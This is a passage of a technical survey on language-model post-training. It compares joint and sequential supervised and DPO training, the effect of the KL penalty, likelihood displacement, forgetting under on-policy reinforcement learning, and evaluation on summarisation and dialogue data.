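Fernando and colleagues proved that suitable data exist by constructing data that make the objectives clash. They then looked for a similar conflict in the two datasets from their experiments, one of human comparisons and one of demonstrations. They compared tokens to match the most similar prompts across the two. Most of these pairs had cosine similarities between about 0.57 and 0.78, and the prompts resembled each other mainly in sentence structure. For some pairs, the preferred answer and the demonstration had a similarity near zero. Fernando and colleagues interpreted this as a possible conflict in labelling, though less conclusive than their constructed example. It is weak evidence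 of a conflict, because questions with the same grammatical form but different subjects should get different answers.

The constructed example contains no contradictory labels either. The conflict arises because one parameter controls the responses to two different prompts. If each prompt had its own parameter, DPO would leave the supervised loss at 0.007 and the gap would disappear. Real models have billions of parameters but use the same ones for every prompt. Experiments are needed to determine how much two kinds of request depend on the same parameters.

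Another assumption is that the labellers are unanimous. When every comparison favours the paragraph, the DPO loss has no minimum and the parameter never stops falling. If labellers instead choose the paragraph 70% of the time, the loss has its minimum at $\theta = 8.3$. The parameter stops there by itself, and the model still obeys the one-sentence request 98% of the time. The equal-weight gap is then less than 0.001. Disagreement of this size is normal, and Ouyang and colleagues' labellers showed it too. But it protects the model only if labellers disagree about the same pair of answers. If a dataset has one label for each pair, a large model can fit each label as though it were unanimous.

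The printed proof also departs from normal practice in ways that matter less. It runs DPO before the supervised stage, and it starts training at 0 rather than at the reference, where DPO normally starts. The rearranged example does neither and still produces a gap. The proof covers only equal weights, but if the loss has no minimum, running DPO for long enough hurts under any weighting that includes the demonstrations.

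The proof also has a small error in its constants. Fernando and colleagues state that the reference parameter is −5, but their formulas for the DPO loss and its gradient fit a reference of −10. At $\theta = 0$, recalculating with −10 gives a gap of 0.27, close to the printed 0.257, while −5 gives 0.13. The gap is positive either way, so the conclusion still holds.

The result's most limiting assumption is that each stage runs to completion. A single parameter has to pass through 5 to get from 10 to −10, so a developer who stopped DPO after 54 steps would have trained in sequence and ended with no gap. With many parameters, the path can miss the joint optimum, so stopping early may only reduce the gap. The developer would also have to check the model on demonstrations throughout the preference stage to know when to stop.

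Developers have other reasons to keep DPO short. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* analyses a "squeezing effect" in DPO on answers that the model did not write itself, in which training for too long makes even the desired answers less likely. The one-parameter model cannot reproduce this effect because it has only two answers per prompt, so any probability the rejected answer loses goes to the preferred one.

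### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

The random switching in the positive theorem is also a practical training method, which Fernando and colleagues named ALRIGHT. A developer chooses $\lambda$ in advance. At $\lambda = 0.75$, about three in four steps use a comparison and the DPO loss, and the rest use a demonstration and the supervised loss. Each step needs only one gradient, so the method uses close to the same amount of compute as training in sequence.

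In the one-parameter example with equal weights, DPO steps starting from $\theta = 10$ are at first about 75 times as large as supervised steps. The parameter decreases until the two kinds of step balance at 5, then stays near 5. Because gradients in this example never exceed ½, the theorem with $\alpha_0 = 1$ bounds the expected gap at 0.14 after ten thousand steps and 0.015 after a million.

ALRIGHT keeps to its proportions even when one objective is already in good shape and the other is lagging. MAXRIGHT chooses by need. It requires an estimate of the lowest value that each loss can reach alone, which the developer gets from two separate training runs. Each step then goes as follows:

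1. Draw one comparison and one demonstration.
2. Compute how far the DPO loss on the comparison lies above its lowest value, and multiply by $\lambda$.
3. Do the same for the supervised loss on the demonstration, and multiply by $1-\lambda$.
4. Take a gradient step on the objective with the larger result.

At $\theta = 10$ in the example, with equal weights, the weighted shortfalls are 0.35 for DPO and 0.003 for the supervised loss. MAXRIGHT therefore chooses DPO until $\theta$ reaches 5, and then trains on whichever objective has the larger weighted shortfall. MAXRIGHT is meant to reduce the larger of the two weighted shortfalls, while ALRIGHT is meant to reduce their sum, so they can reach different trade-offs for the same $\lambda$. Both approaches lead to Pareto-optimal models under suitable conditions.

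Evaluating both losses at every step takes memory, so Fernando and colleagues added a version that computes both shortfalls only every $k$ steps. In between, it updates the shortfall for the objective it is training and keeps the last value for the other. In a test on a small model, computing both shortfalls at every step kept the model near the chosen trade-off but slowed training. With $k = 1000$, the model swung back and forth between the objectives, much as it would in a series of short sequential stages.

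*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists this work as a remedy for forgetting, under joint training with convergence guarantees. The guarantee covers ALRIGHT in the simplified convex model. Fernando and colleagues gave none for MAXRIGHT, which they supported by experiment. *AutoMixAlign*, a related method, trains a specialist for each of several preference tasks, then trains one general model that prioritizes the tasks where its loss most exceeds the specialist's. It provably converges at a rate of $O(1/\sqrt{T})$ in the convex case. However, all its tasks use DPO, so the proof doesn't directly cover a mixture of DPO and imitation.

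### Tests on two language models

Fernando and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and on Meta's Llama-3-8B. The demonstrations came from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4, and the comparisons came from a version of HH-RLHF. They used 24,000 demonstrations for each model, with 8,000 comparisons for Pythia and 6,000 for Llama. They trained the models with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to some of its layers.

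The experiments compared ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT with sequential training and with Mix, a method that computes both gradients at every step and follows their weighted average. Mix has the same objective as ALRIGHT but less randomness. It took over 50% longer than sequential training on Pythia and up to 58% longer on Llama. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little running time, and in some settings they were faster than sequential training.

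To sum up a model's performance on both losses, the team used the ideal distance:

$$\sqrt{\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\mathcal{L}^*_{\text{DPO}}\big)^2+\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\mathcal{L}^*_{\text{SFT}}\big)^2}$$

The starred values are the lowest losses from training on each objective alone. The ideal point combines the two, but there may be no model that achieves both. In the theorem's example, with the constants that fit its formulas, the best compromise has an optimality gap of zero and an ideal distance of 3.6. A large ideal distance can therefore come from a real trade-off between the objectives.

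In the main Pythia experiment, which ran DPO before supervised training, the sequential models ended up biased towards the demonstrations, even with five passes of DPO and only one of supervised training. In the appendix, which uses the usual order of supervised training first, the bias reversed. Sequential training did better on the DPO loss, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT matched or beat it on the supervised loss and on ideal distance. In both orders, the objective trained last had the advantage, as one would expect if the second stage was overwriting the first. On Llama, also with the supervised stage first, the difference was smaller. The alternating methods reached comparable or better trade-offs, and MAXRIGHT had the best ideal distance throughout.

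Two other measures of the Llama models' performance do not depend on the training losses. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For the win rate, GPT-4-Turbo compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the comparison data's test split. The table in the main text doesn't give the order of the sequential stages, but the appendix describes a configuration shared with the other Llama results, so the supervised stage came first. Sequential training split four passes between the two stages, and DPO got one, two or three of them to match the three values of $\lambda$.

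| Method | Win rate (%), $\lambda$ = 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75 | MMLU (%), $\lambda$ = 0.25 / 0.5 / 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2 / 65.6 / 59.4 | 73.2 / 72.8 / 72.7 |
| Mix | 81.9 / 84.2 / 88.4 | 73.5 / 73.4 / 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 / 85.8 / 87.3 | 74.7 / 72.7 / 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 / 86.1 / 83.8 | 72.4 / 73.4 / 74.2 |

The MMLU results are mixed. ALRIGHT scored just below sequential training at $\lambda = 0.5$, and MAXRIGHT scored below it at $\lambda = 0.25$, although Fernando and colleagues wrote that their methods consistently beat the baselines on MMLU. In any case, MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which neither dataset was meant to teach.

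The win rates differ by 20 to 31 points between sequential training and the alternating methods, which is too much to attribute to noise. The judge ranked the sequentially trained models far lower on prompts from the preference dataset, which is not quite what the theorem predicts. Those models finished with DPO, so they should have retained what they learned from the preferences and lost some of what they learned from the demonstrations. Evidently, a low DPO loss did not make the judge prefer a model's answers.

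One explanation is that the judge was rewarding what the demonstrations had taught. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, and a close relative of GPT-4 judged the answers. The preferred answers in the comparison data are often short and casual, and some are poor. One, on teaching children to cooperate, suggests punishing those who don't. In the appendix's sample answers, a sequentially trained model answers a question about what goes in a tackle box with "Lures for fish. And stuff. Hooks. And maybe a worm." The alternating models list fishing gear in full sentences, much as GPT-4 would. If that is typical, sequential training erased something useful the model had learned in the supervised stage, which lowered its preference score.

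The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, may also have favoured length. When asked how to keep coffee grounds fresh, the Llama model trained with ALRIGHT wrote more than 200 words, while the comparison answer had 55. GPT-4-Turbo preferred the longer answer, even though it recommended grinding beans just before brewing and later suggested buying pre-ground coffee.

The comparison wasn't quite even, either. The team first ran ALRIGHT to find a set of good trade-offs, then used that set and the lowest loss on each objective separately to decide when to stop the joint methods. Sequential training had no such rule and used all its passes. Since sequential training works in the one-parameter example if it stops early, a fairer test would also have chosen the best checkpoint from the DPO stage. The win-rate difference is probably too large for stopping to explain all of it. But Mix did about as well as the two alternating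 methods, which suggests that most of the gain came from having both kinds of data present throughout training rather than from any particular way of alternating.

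## How preference training changes what the first stage taught

During the preference stage, only the starting parameters and the KL penalty keep the model close to what it learned from the demonstrations. For a single prompt, we can calculate exactly how strong this effect is.

### What the KL penalty preserves

For one prompt, the penalised objective is the average, over the model's answers, of the reward minus $\beta$ times a log ratio. Rewriting the reward $r(y)$ as $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ merges the two terms:

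$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The quantities $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to one. Dividing each by their total $Z$ gives a proper probability distribution $\pi^*$, the same solution from which DPO starts. The objective then becomes, as Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) write it in *Retaining by Doing*,

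$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*] + \beta\log Z$$

The second term doesn't depend on the model being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$.

Suppose that, for the request "Summarise this post in one sentence", the reference model gives a one-sentence answer with probability 0.9 and a long one with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores the long one 1 point higher. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point lead means labellers would pick the long answer 73% of the time. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the long answer by $e^{1/\beta}$.

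| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Probability of the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 0.999 |

Giving the long answer every time would raise the average reward by 0.9. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty for doing so would be 2.3, so the model shifts only partway toward the long answer. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty would be 0.23, and the model almost never gives the short answer.

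A far smaller lead would also reverse the reference model's habit, since the long answer becomes the more likely one once its lead exceeds $\beta\log 9$. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is 0.22 points, the lead the formula assigns when labellers choose the long answer 55% of the time. At 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, labellers would need to choose it only 51% of the time. These figures apply at the optimum, and developers usually stop training well before reaching it, so they don't predict how a given model will behave.

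The formula also shows that when two one-sentence summaries have the same reward, the penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities exactly as the supervised stage left it. Answers that the reference model almost never gives remain rare unless their reward is much higher. But the penalty doesn't specifically protect instruction-following. If the reference model follows an instruction 90% of the time, answers that follow it start with an advantage of 2.2 in log-odds, which a large enough difference in reward cancels.

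The penalty covers only prompts in the preference data, so the model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how the changed parameters generalise. Suppose the comparisons cover only requests without a length limit, and training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises the log-odds of a long answer by 10. If that whole shift carried over to requests for one sentence, a model that used to follow them 99% of the time would follow them 0.4% of the time, with no increase in the penalty. In practice only part of the shift would carry over, and the formula can't be used to calculate how much.

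### DPO can make preferred answers less likely

In theory, DPO and PPO have the same optimum. But DPO learns from stored pairs of answers, and its loss depends only on how much more the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.5, the rejected one 0.4, and all others 0.1 in total. If training changes these to 0.1, 0.001 and 0.899, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01 at $\beta = 1$, even though most of the probability has moved to answers that nobody compared. PPO would sample those answers and score them with the reward model.

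In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred answers while the preference loss also falls. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They produced both kinds with a very simple experiment. They trained models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but the tokens that gained were other spellings, such as "yes". When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and among the tokens that gained most was "Yes". (These are the lowest points during training, averaged over ten prompts.)

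This happens because of how a model chooses its next token. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and each token has its own list. A token is more likely when the inner product of its list and the hidden state is larger. A DPO step moves the hidden state along the difference between the preferred token's list and the rejected token's list. Whatever the two lists have in common cancels out, and any third token whose list aligns with the difference becomes more likely.

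An invented example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" its most likely answer. Each token has two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for plainness, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Adding twice this difference to the hidden state raises the score of "Yes" by 4, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 4. A model that started with 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes" ends with 24% "No", 0.05% "Never" and 76% "Yes".

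For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states over the preferred answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

In experiments that ran DPO on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the preferred answers lost more probability the higher a subset's score was, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer in a pair into the other did not predict the effect.

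In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one. Pairs that teach brevity also have this pattern, so DPO may be a risky way to teach a model to keep to one sentence. This is a conjecture, because the harm Razin and colleagues demonstrated involved refusals.

One experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO) to try to make two instruction-tuned models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers per request, and the preference data favoured refusals. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most pairs contained two very similar answers. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out requests. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the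 fall.

Here the preference stage clearly undid what it should have strengthened, but this is probably not typical. DPO often improves general instruction following, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

### Training on the model's own answers

The models in that experiment generated the refusals themselves, but before training began. Reinforcement learning instead draws new answers from the model throughout training. Several studies have found that training on these new answers, known as on-policy training, preserves earlier abilities, even without a KL penalty.

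In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They compared supervised training with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new skill and keeping earlier abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised training, most steeply when the new skill was mathematics.

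One of the two ways GRPO differs from supervised training is that it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the science questions to separate the effects of these two differences.

| Method | Source of the answers | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model in training | Yes | Less |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model in training | No | Less |
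| Supervised training | Fixed | No | More |
| SimPO | Fixed | Yes | More |

The difference in forgetting came from the source of the answers. SimPO is closely related to DPO, so DPO on stored answers may also cause forgetting, as supervised training does. But DPO, unlike SimPO, uses a reference model, which might limit the forgetting.

The formula for $\pi^*$ helps to explain the result. With a pass–fail reward, letting $\beta$ shrink to zero removes every failing answer and leaves the passing ones in their original proportions. If the reference model passes 40% of the time, the new model's KL divergence from it is only $\log(1/0.4) = 0.92$. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the model closest to its starting point that always passes, even without a penalty. Supervised training instead moves the model towards the passing answers it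 is given, which it may almost never have written itself.

This argument is weaker for human preferences. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so there is usually one best answer. Of the models that earn the highest reward, the one closest to the model before preference training then gives that answer every time, however rare it was before.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the image experiment. In that experiment, supervised training could even cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the researchers chose the correct labels that required the smallest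 KL change.

Chen and colleagues obtained similar results with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks, which were instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic reasoning. The instruction-following prompts were in the style of IFEval, a benchmark of requirements that a program can check. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the supervised answers. The table shows the results for the largest models. The loss is the average fall on the other tasks, and AlpacaEval measures a model's win rate against GPT-4.

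| Model and training | Gain on checkable instructions (points) | Loss on other tasks (points) | AlpacaEval win rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 25.2 | 27.8 | 41.6 → 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 41.6 → 43.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 24.2 | 5.6 | 36.5 → 22.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 17.0 | 0.2 | 36.5 → 35.2 |

In this case, supervised instruction training produced the models that followed instructions best, but a judge rated their answers much lower. In the other direction, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning on models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family caused negligible loss in instruction following, as measured by IFEval.

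Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. The exception was Llama trained on checkable instructions, so the penalty may matter more for instruction following than the overall result suggests.

Chen and colleagues found that models still forgot a great deal when they learned from correct answers they had written before training. Llama 3.2 1B, trained this way on multiple-choice questions, lost 34.6 points on other tasks. In tests on two Qwen models, writing new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the loss to little or nothing. DPO on answers that the reference model wrote once, as Rafailov and colleagues outlined it, resembles the less successful method. However, Chen and colleagues tested supervised training on such answers, not DPO.

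They disagreed with Shenfeld and colleagues about how closely KL divergence tracks forgetting, finding a correlation of only 0.52 across their experiments on two small models. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the larger Llama model's answers to the multiple-choice questions caused three times as much KL divergence as training it on its own earlier answers, but slightly less forgetting.

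The theoretical case for reinforcement learning also depends on each method's target. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analysed a model with one old and one new behaviour. Supervised training on new data alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty keeps the old behaviour, but in their analysis its target distribution includes that behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that the comparison so depends on the targets as well as the objectives. Supervised training that includes old examples can also keep the old behaviour's weight from falling to zero.

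Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, raised the more practical objection that the supervised runs in such comparisons may simply have used steps that were too large. They repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and multiple-choice questions, which had shown the worst supervised forgetting. With a different learning rate and batch size, supervised training matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gentler settings lowered the score on the new task by about 1 point and preserved 9.3 points on the old ones.

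Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate and found that it reduced forgetting but also reduced the gain, even with more training. Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared many settings. The learning rate therefore may not explain every result, but its effect weakens the claim that training on fixed answers necessarily causes forgetting. Joshi and colleagues also found an exception on bar-exam questions, where their best supervised model gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while a method that trained on the model's own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. They left DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks as open questions.

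This evidence is only indirect for the preference stage, because the rewards were for correct answers, not human preferences. In the one-sentence summary example, the reference model writes a long answer one time in ten. Reinforcement learning would soon sample a long answer, and would reinforce it if the reward model scored long answers higher. Sampling from the model avoids unnecessary changes, but it doesn't stop the model from learning to disobey instructions when disobedience earns a higher reward.

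### Repairing damage from the supervised stage

A second stage can also restore abilities that the first one damaged. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) showed this in an early draft, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, using a card game in which the player must combine the values of four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the harder test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so a model that had only memorised the training rule would fail.

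Llama-3.2-11B's success rate on the changed rules peaked at 17.5% early in supervised training and fell to 9.0% by the end of that stage, even though performance under the original rules kept improving. PPO then raised it to 15.4%, recovering three quarters of the loss. Qwen-2.5-7B's rate fell from 19.7% to 17.1% and recovered almost completely.

PPO did not take either model past its early peak, and when supervised training had run much longer, PPO could no longer restore the lost ability. Jin and colleagues found that the loss and recovery came mainly from rotations of certain directions in the weight matrices, while the strengths of those directions barely changed. Resetting the directions in the first quarter of the layers, or those with the largest strengths, recovered 70% to 80% of performance on the changed rules.

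The experiment shows that moving away from the demonstrations can be an improvement. The supervised stage had taught a narrow habit along with a skill, and a penalty strong enough to preserve everything that stage taught would have preserved the habit too. However, the reward came from the rules of the game, so the experiment doesn't show that human preferences would have the same effect.

### Training on one preference after another

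Bhandari and colleagues, whose results on helpfulness and honesty were discussed above, made the most detailed measurements of a later preference stage. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on four pairs of objectives, each in both orders. Besides HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, they used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers for qualities such as verbosity and coherence. The second stage started from the first-stage model and also used it as the DPO reference model.

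The table shows how the second stage affected the first objective. As before, the margin and accuracy measure changes from the original model, which has a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50%.

| Dataset and order | Margin on the first objective | Accuracy on the first objective (%) | Mean gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0 → 61.4 | −0.004 |
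| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1 → 55.4 | −0.007 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1 → 80.1 | 0.000 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0 → 57.0 | −0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6 → 95.9 | −0.003 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3 → 57.4 | +0.028 |
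| UltraFeedback: instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1 → 87.8 | +0.004 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4 → 84.1 | −0.001 |

The largest relative loss was in helpfulness on HH-RLHF, where harmlessness training removed 69% of the margin. The order of training was not the only cause, because the two objectives interfered with each other from the start. When harmlessness training came first, it lowered helpfulness accuracy from the original model's 50% to 38.1%, before the model had any helpfulness training to forget. Helpfulness training likewise lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%.

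The strength of the training signal also affected how well the first preference lasted. Many harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which makes them easy to learn. The preference for harmless answers remained intact after helpfulness training, but helpfulness accuracy fell by almost ten points when harmlessness training came second.

Instruction following and honesty reinforced each other. Training on instruction following alone raised the honesty margin to 7.471, and training on honesty alone raised the instruction-following margin to 6.152. After both stages, the honesty margin reached 13.572 and the instruction-following margin reached 15.745. Both sets of ratings cover the same kind of general-purpose answers, and a good answer probably tends to score well on both. These results are encouraging for instruction following as measured by ratings,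 but they don't test whether a model keeps to a word limit.

The averages also hid large differences between pairs. Bhandari and colleagues divided the test pairs into quarters by how strongly the model preferred the right answer after the first stage. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the quarter with the strongest preference lost the most and the quarter with the weakest hardly changed. On UltraFeedback, the quarter with the strongest preference gained the most in both training orders.

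The gradients show little direct opposition. If two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.007, a small step harms the old objective by only 0.7% of what it gains on the new one. But in the HH-RLHF run with that cosine, the helpfulness margin fell by about half as much as the harmlessness margin rose. Bhandari and colleagues therefore suggested indirect causes, such as parameter drift or the absence of the earlier data.

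Noise weakens this evidence. The cosine was measured only five to eight times per run, using small batches of examples. If each gradient contained unrelated noise ten times as large as its signal, the cosine would be about −0.01 even if the two signals were exactly opposite.

They also compared the trained LoRA adapters. The second stage moved each adapter in a direction nearly perpendicular to the first-stage adapter, but this result is not very informative. LoRA adapters start from random values, which for adapters of this shape usually have a total length of about 48.9. After the first stage, the adapters' lengths were between 48.8 and 49.4 in all eight runs, so they still consisted mostly of their random starting values. Almost any update would be nearly perpendicular to those values.

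Because both stages used DPO, these results apply to two-stage training only by analogy. The researchers tested one model, using LoRA and a single random seed, and full fine-tuning might give different results. They also scored stored answers instead of having the models write new ones, so it is unclear whether users would have noticed the changes.

Every preference score in the study compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, so the margin between them could rise even if both became much less likely, as in likelihood displacement. The supervised loss on held-out demonstrations would reveal such a drop because it depends only on the probability of the demonstrated answer.

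## Measuring both objectives on summarisation and dialogue

Losses and preference margins describe how a model scores stored answers, but users read the answers it writes. To find out whether a change in those numbers matters, researchers have to give the model new prompts and judge its answers. They have mostly done this with summarisation and open-ended dialogue. Both tasks have data for both training stages, and the answers are short enough for a person to compare two of them easily. Neither task has a single right answer, so labellers can prefer one answer to another. Most of the usual scores measure preference, though. The few that measure closeness to the demonstrations are crude, and hardly any measure how well the model follows instructions.

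### The data

Reddit users often add a short summary to a long post under the heading "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues started from about three million such posts and kept those that came from forums a general reader could follow and had summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They chose this narrow range to limit the effect of length on quality. Nearly two thirds of the remaining posts come from forums about relationships or dating.

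The team passed over the more common test set, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, because copying sentences from the article scores too well on it. On a seven-point scale, labellers gave the first three sentences of an article 6.23 on average and the official summary 5.54. Length explained most of that difference, but the three sentences still scored slightly higher after the team corrected for it. The official summaries are "highlights" taken from the news sites, and the worst of them omit a key point or add facts that the article doesn't contain, so a model that imitated them perfectly would reproduce those faults.

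For dialogue, many researchers use the data from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023). *AlpacaFarm* divides 42,000 instructions into 10,000 for the supervised stage, 10,000 for comparisons, 20,000 without labels for methods such as PPO, and 2,000 for tuning. The test set has 805 other instructions from five public collections. One is "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression", and another asks for help with neater handwriting. Wang and colleagues call this task dialogue, although each item is one instruction and one answer.

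HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, is closer to real dialogue because its comparisons come from conversations with an assistant, but it has no separate demonstrations. Its labels are also noisy. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Anthropic's researchers agreed poorly with the crowdworkers on average.

| Data | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Usual opponent in a win rate |
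|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 123,169 posts with the posters' summaries | 64,832 pairs of summaries | The poster's summary |
| AlpacaFarm | 10,000 instructions, answered by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions | An answer by text-davinci-003 |
| HH-RLHF | None | Pairs of assistant replies | The preferred reply |

On TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, the model's responses are compared with responses from the same source as the demonstrations. A model that imitated this source perfectly, including its poor answers, would win half the time. A win rate well above 50% means that the model has moved away from the demonstrations, if only by avoiding their worst examples. Such a win rate can't also be evidence that the model has kept everything the demonstrations taught.

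### Closeness to a reference answer

ROUGE-L compares an answer with a reference by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of that sequence and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two texts, the usual version is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}$$

Suppose the reference summary for the beach post is "First date, going to the beach, terrified", which has seven words. The false summary "First date, going to the beach, married" shares six of them in order and scores 12/14, or 0.86. "Nervous about my first date at the beach" has eight words and shares only "first", "date", "the" and "beach", so it scores 8/15, or 0.53.

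ROUGE-L tracks the supervised objective because it compares the model's output with a reference, which is a demonstration the model hasn't seen. Like that objective, it does not distinguish a synonym from an error, but it has the additional fault of giving synonyms no credit at all. It suits summaries better than dialogue, where two good answers about the Great Depression may share few words.

BARTScore, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2021, doesn't require exact word matches, so "scared" can earn some credit where the reference has "terrified". It uses BART, a pretrained language model, to calculate the average log probability per token of one text given another. Scores are negative, and higher is better. A score of −4 corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. The probability of the summary given the post partly reflects faithfulness, while the probability of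 the reference given the summary is more a measure of coverage. Both scores depend on the probabilities BART assigns, so a fluent but false summary can score well, and scores from different versions of BART aren't comparable.

The supervised loss on held-out demonstrations is the most direct measure of the instruction-following objective, and it can be computed without generating answers. Researchers rarely report it after preference training.

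### What labellers preferred

Stiennon and colleagues collected their human judgments carefully. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities that a reader who knew the story would miss. They then compared the two summaries. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

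These labellers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. AlpacaFarm later showed a similar pattern on general instructions, where PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 44% to 55%. In both cases, the model trained only by imitation did somewhat worse than the source of its demonstrations, and the preference-trained model did better than that source.

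Length accounts for part of the gain. The preference-trained summaries tended towards the upper end of the permitted length range, and longer summaries can cover more. To control for length, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labellers' choice from which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then set the length term to zero, as if the summaries were equally long. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate fell by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

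The training data was also unequal, and no regression can correct for that. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelling, and the team couldn't afford to collect demonstrations of equal cost and quality. The experiment shows that a preference stage improved on imitating Reddit users, but a supervised model trained on summaries by careful professionals might have come closer to the preference-trained model.

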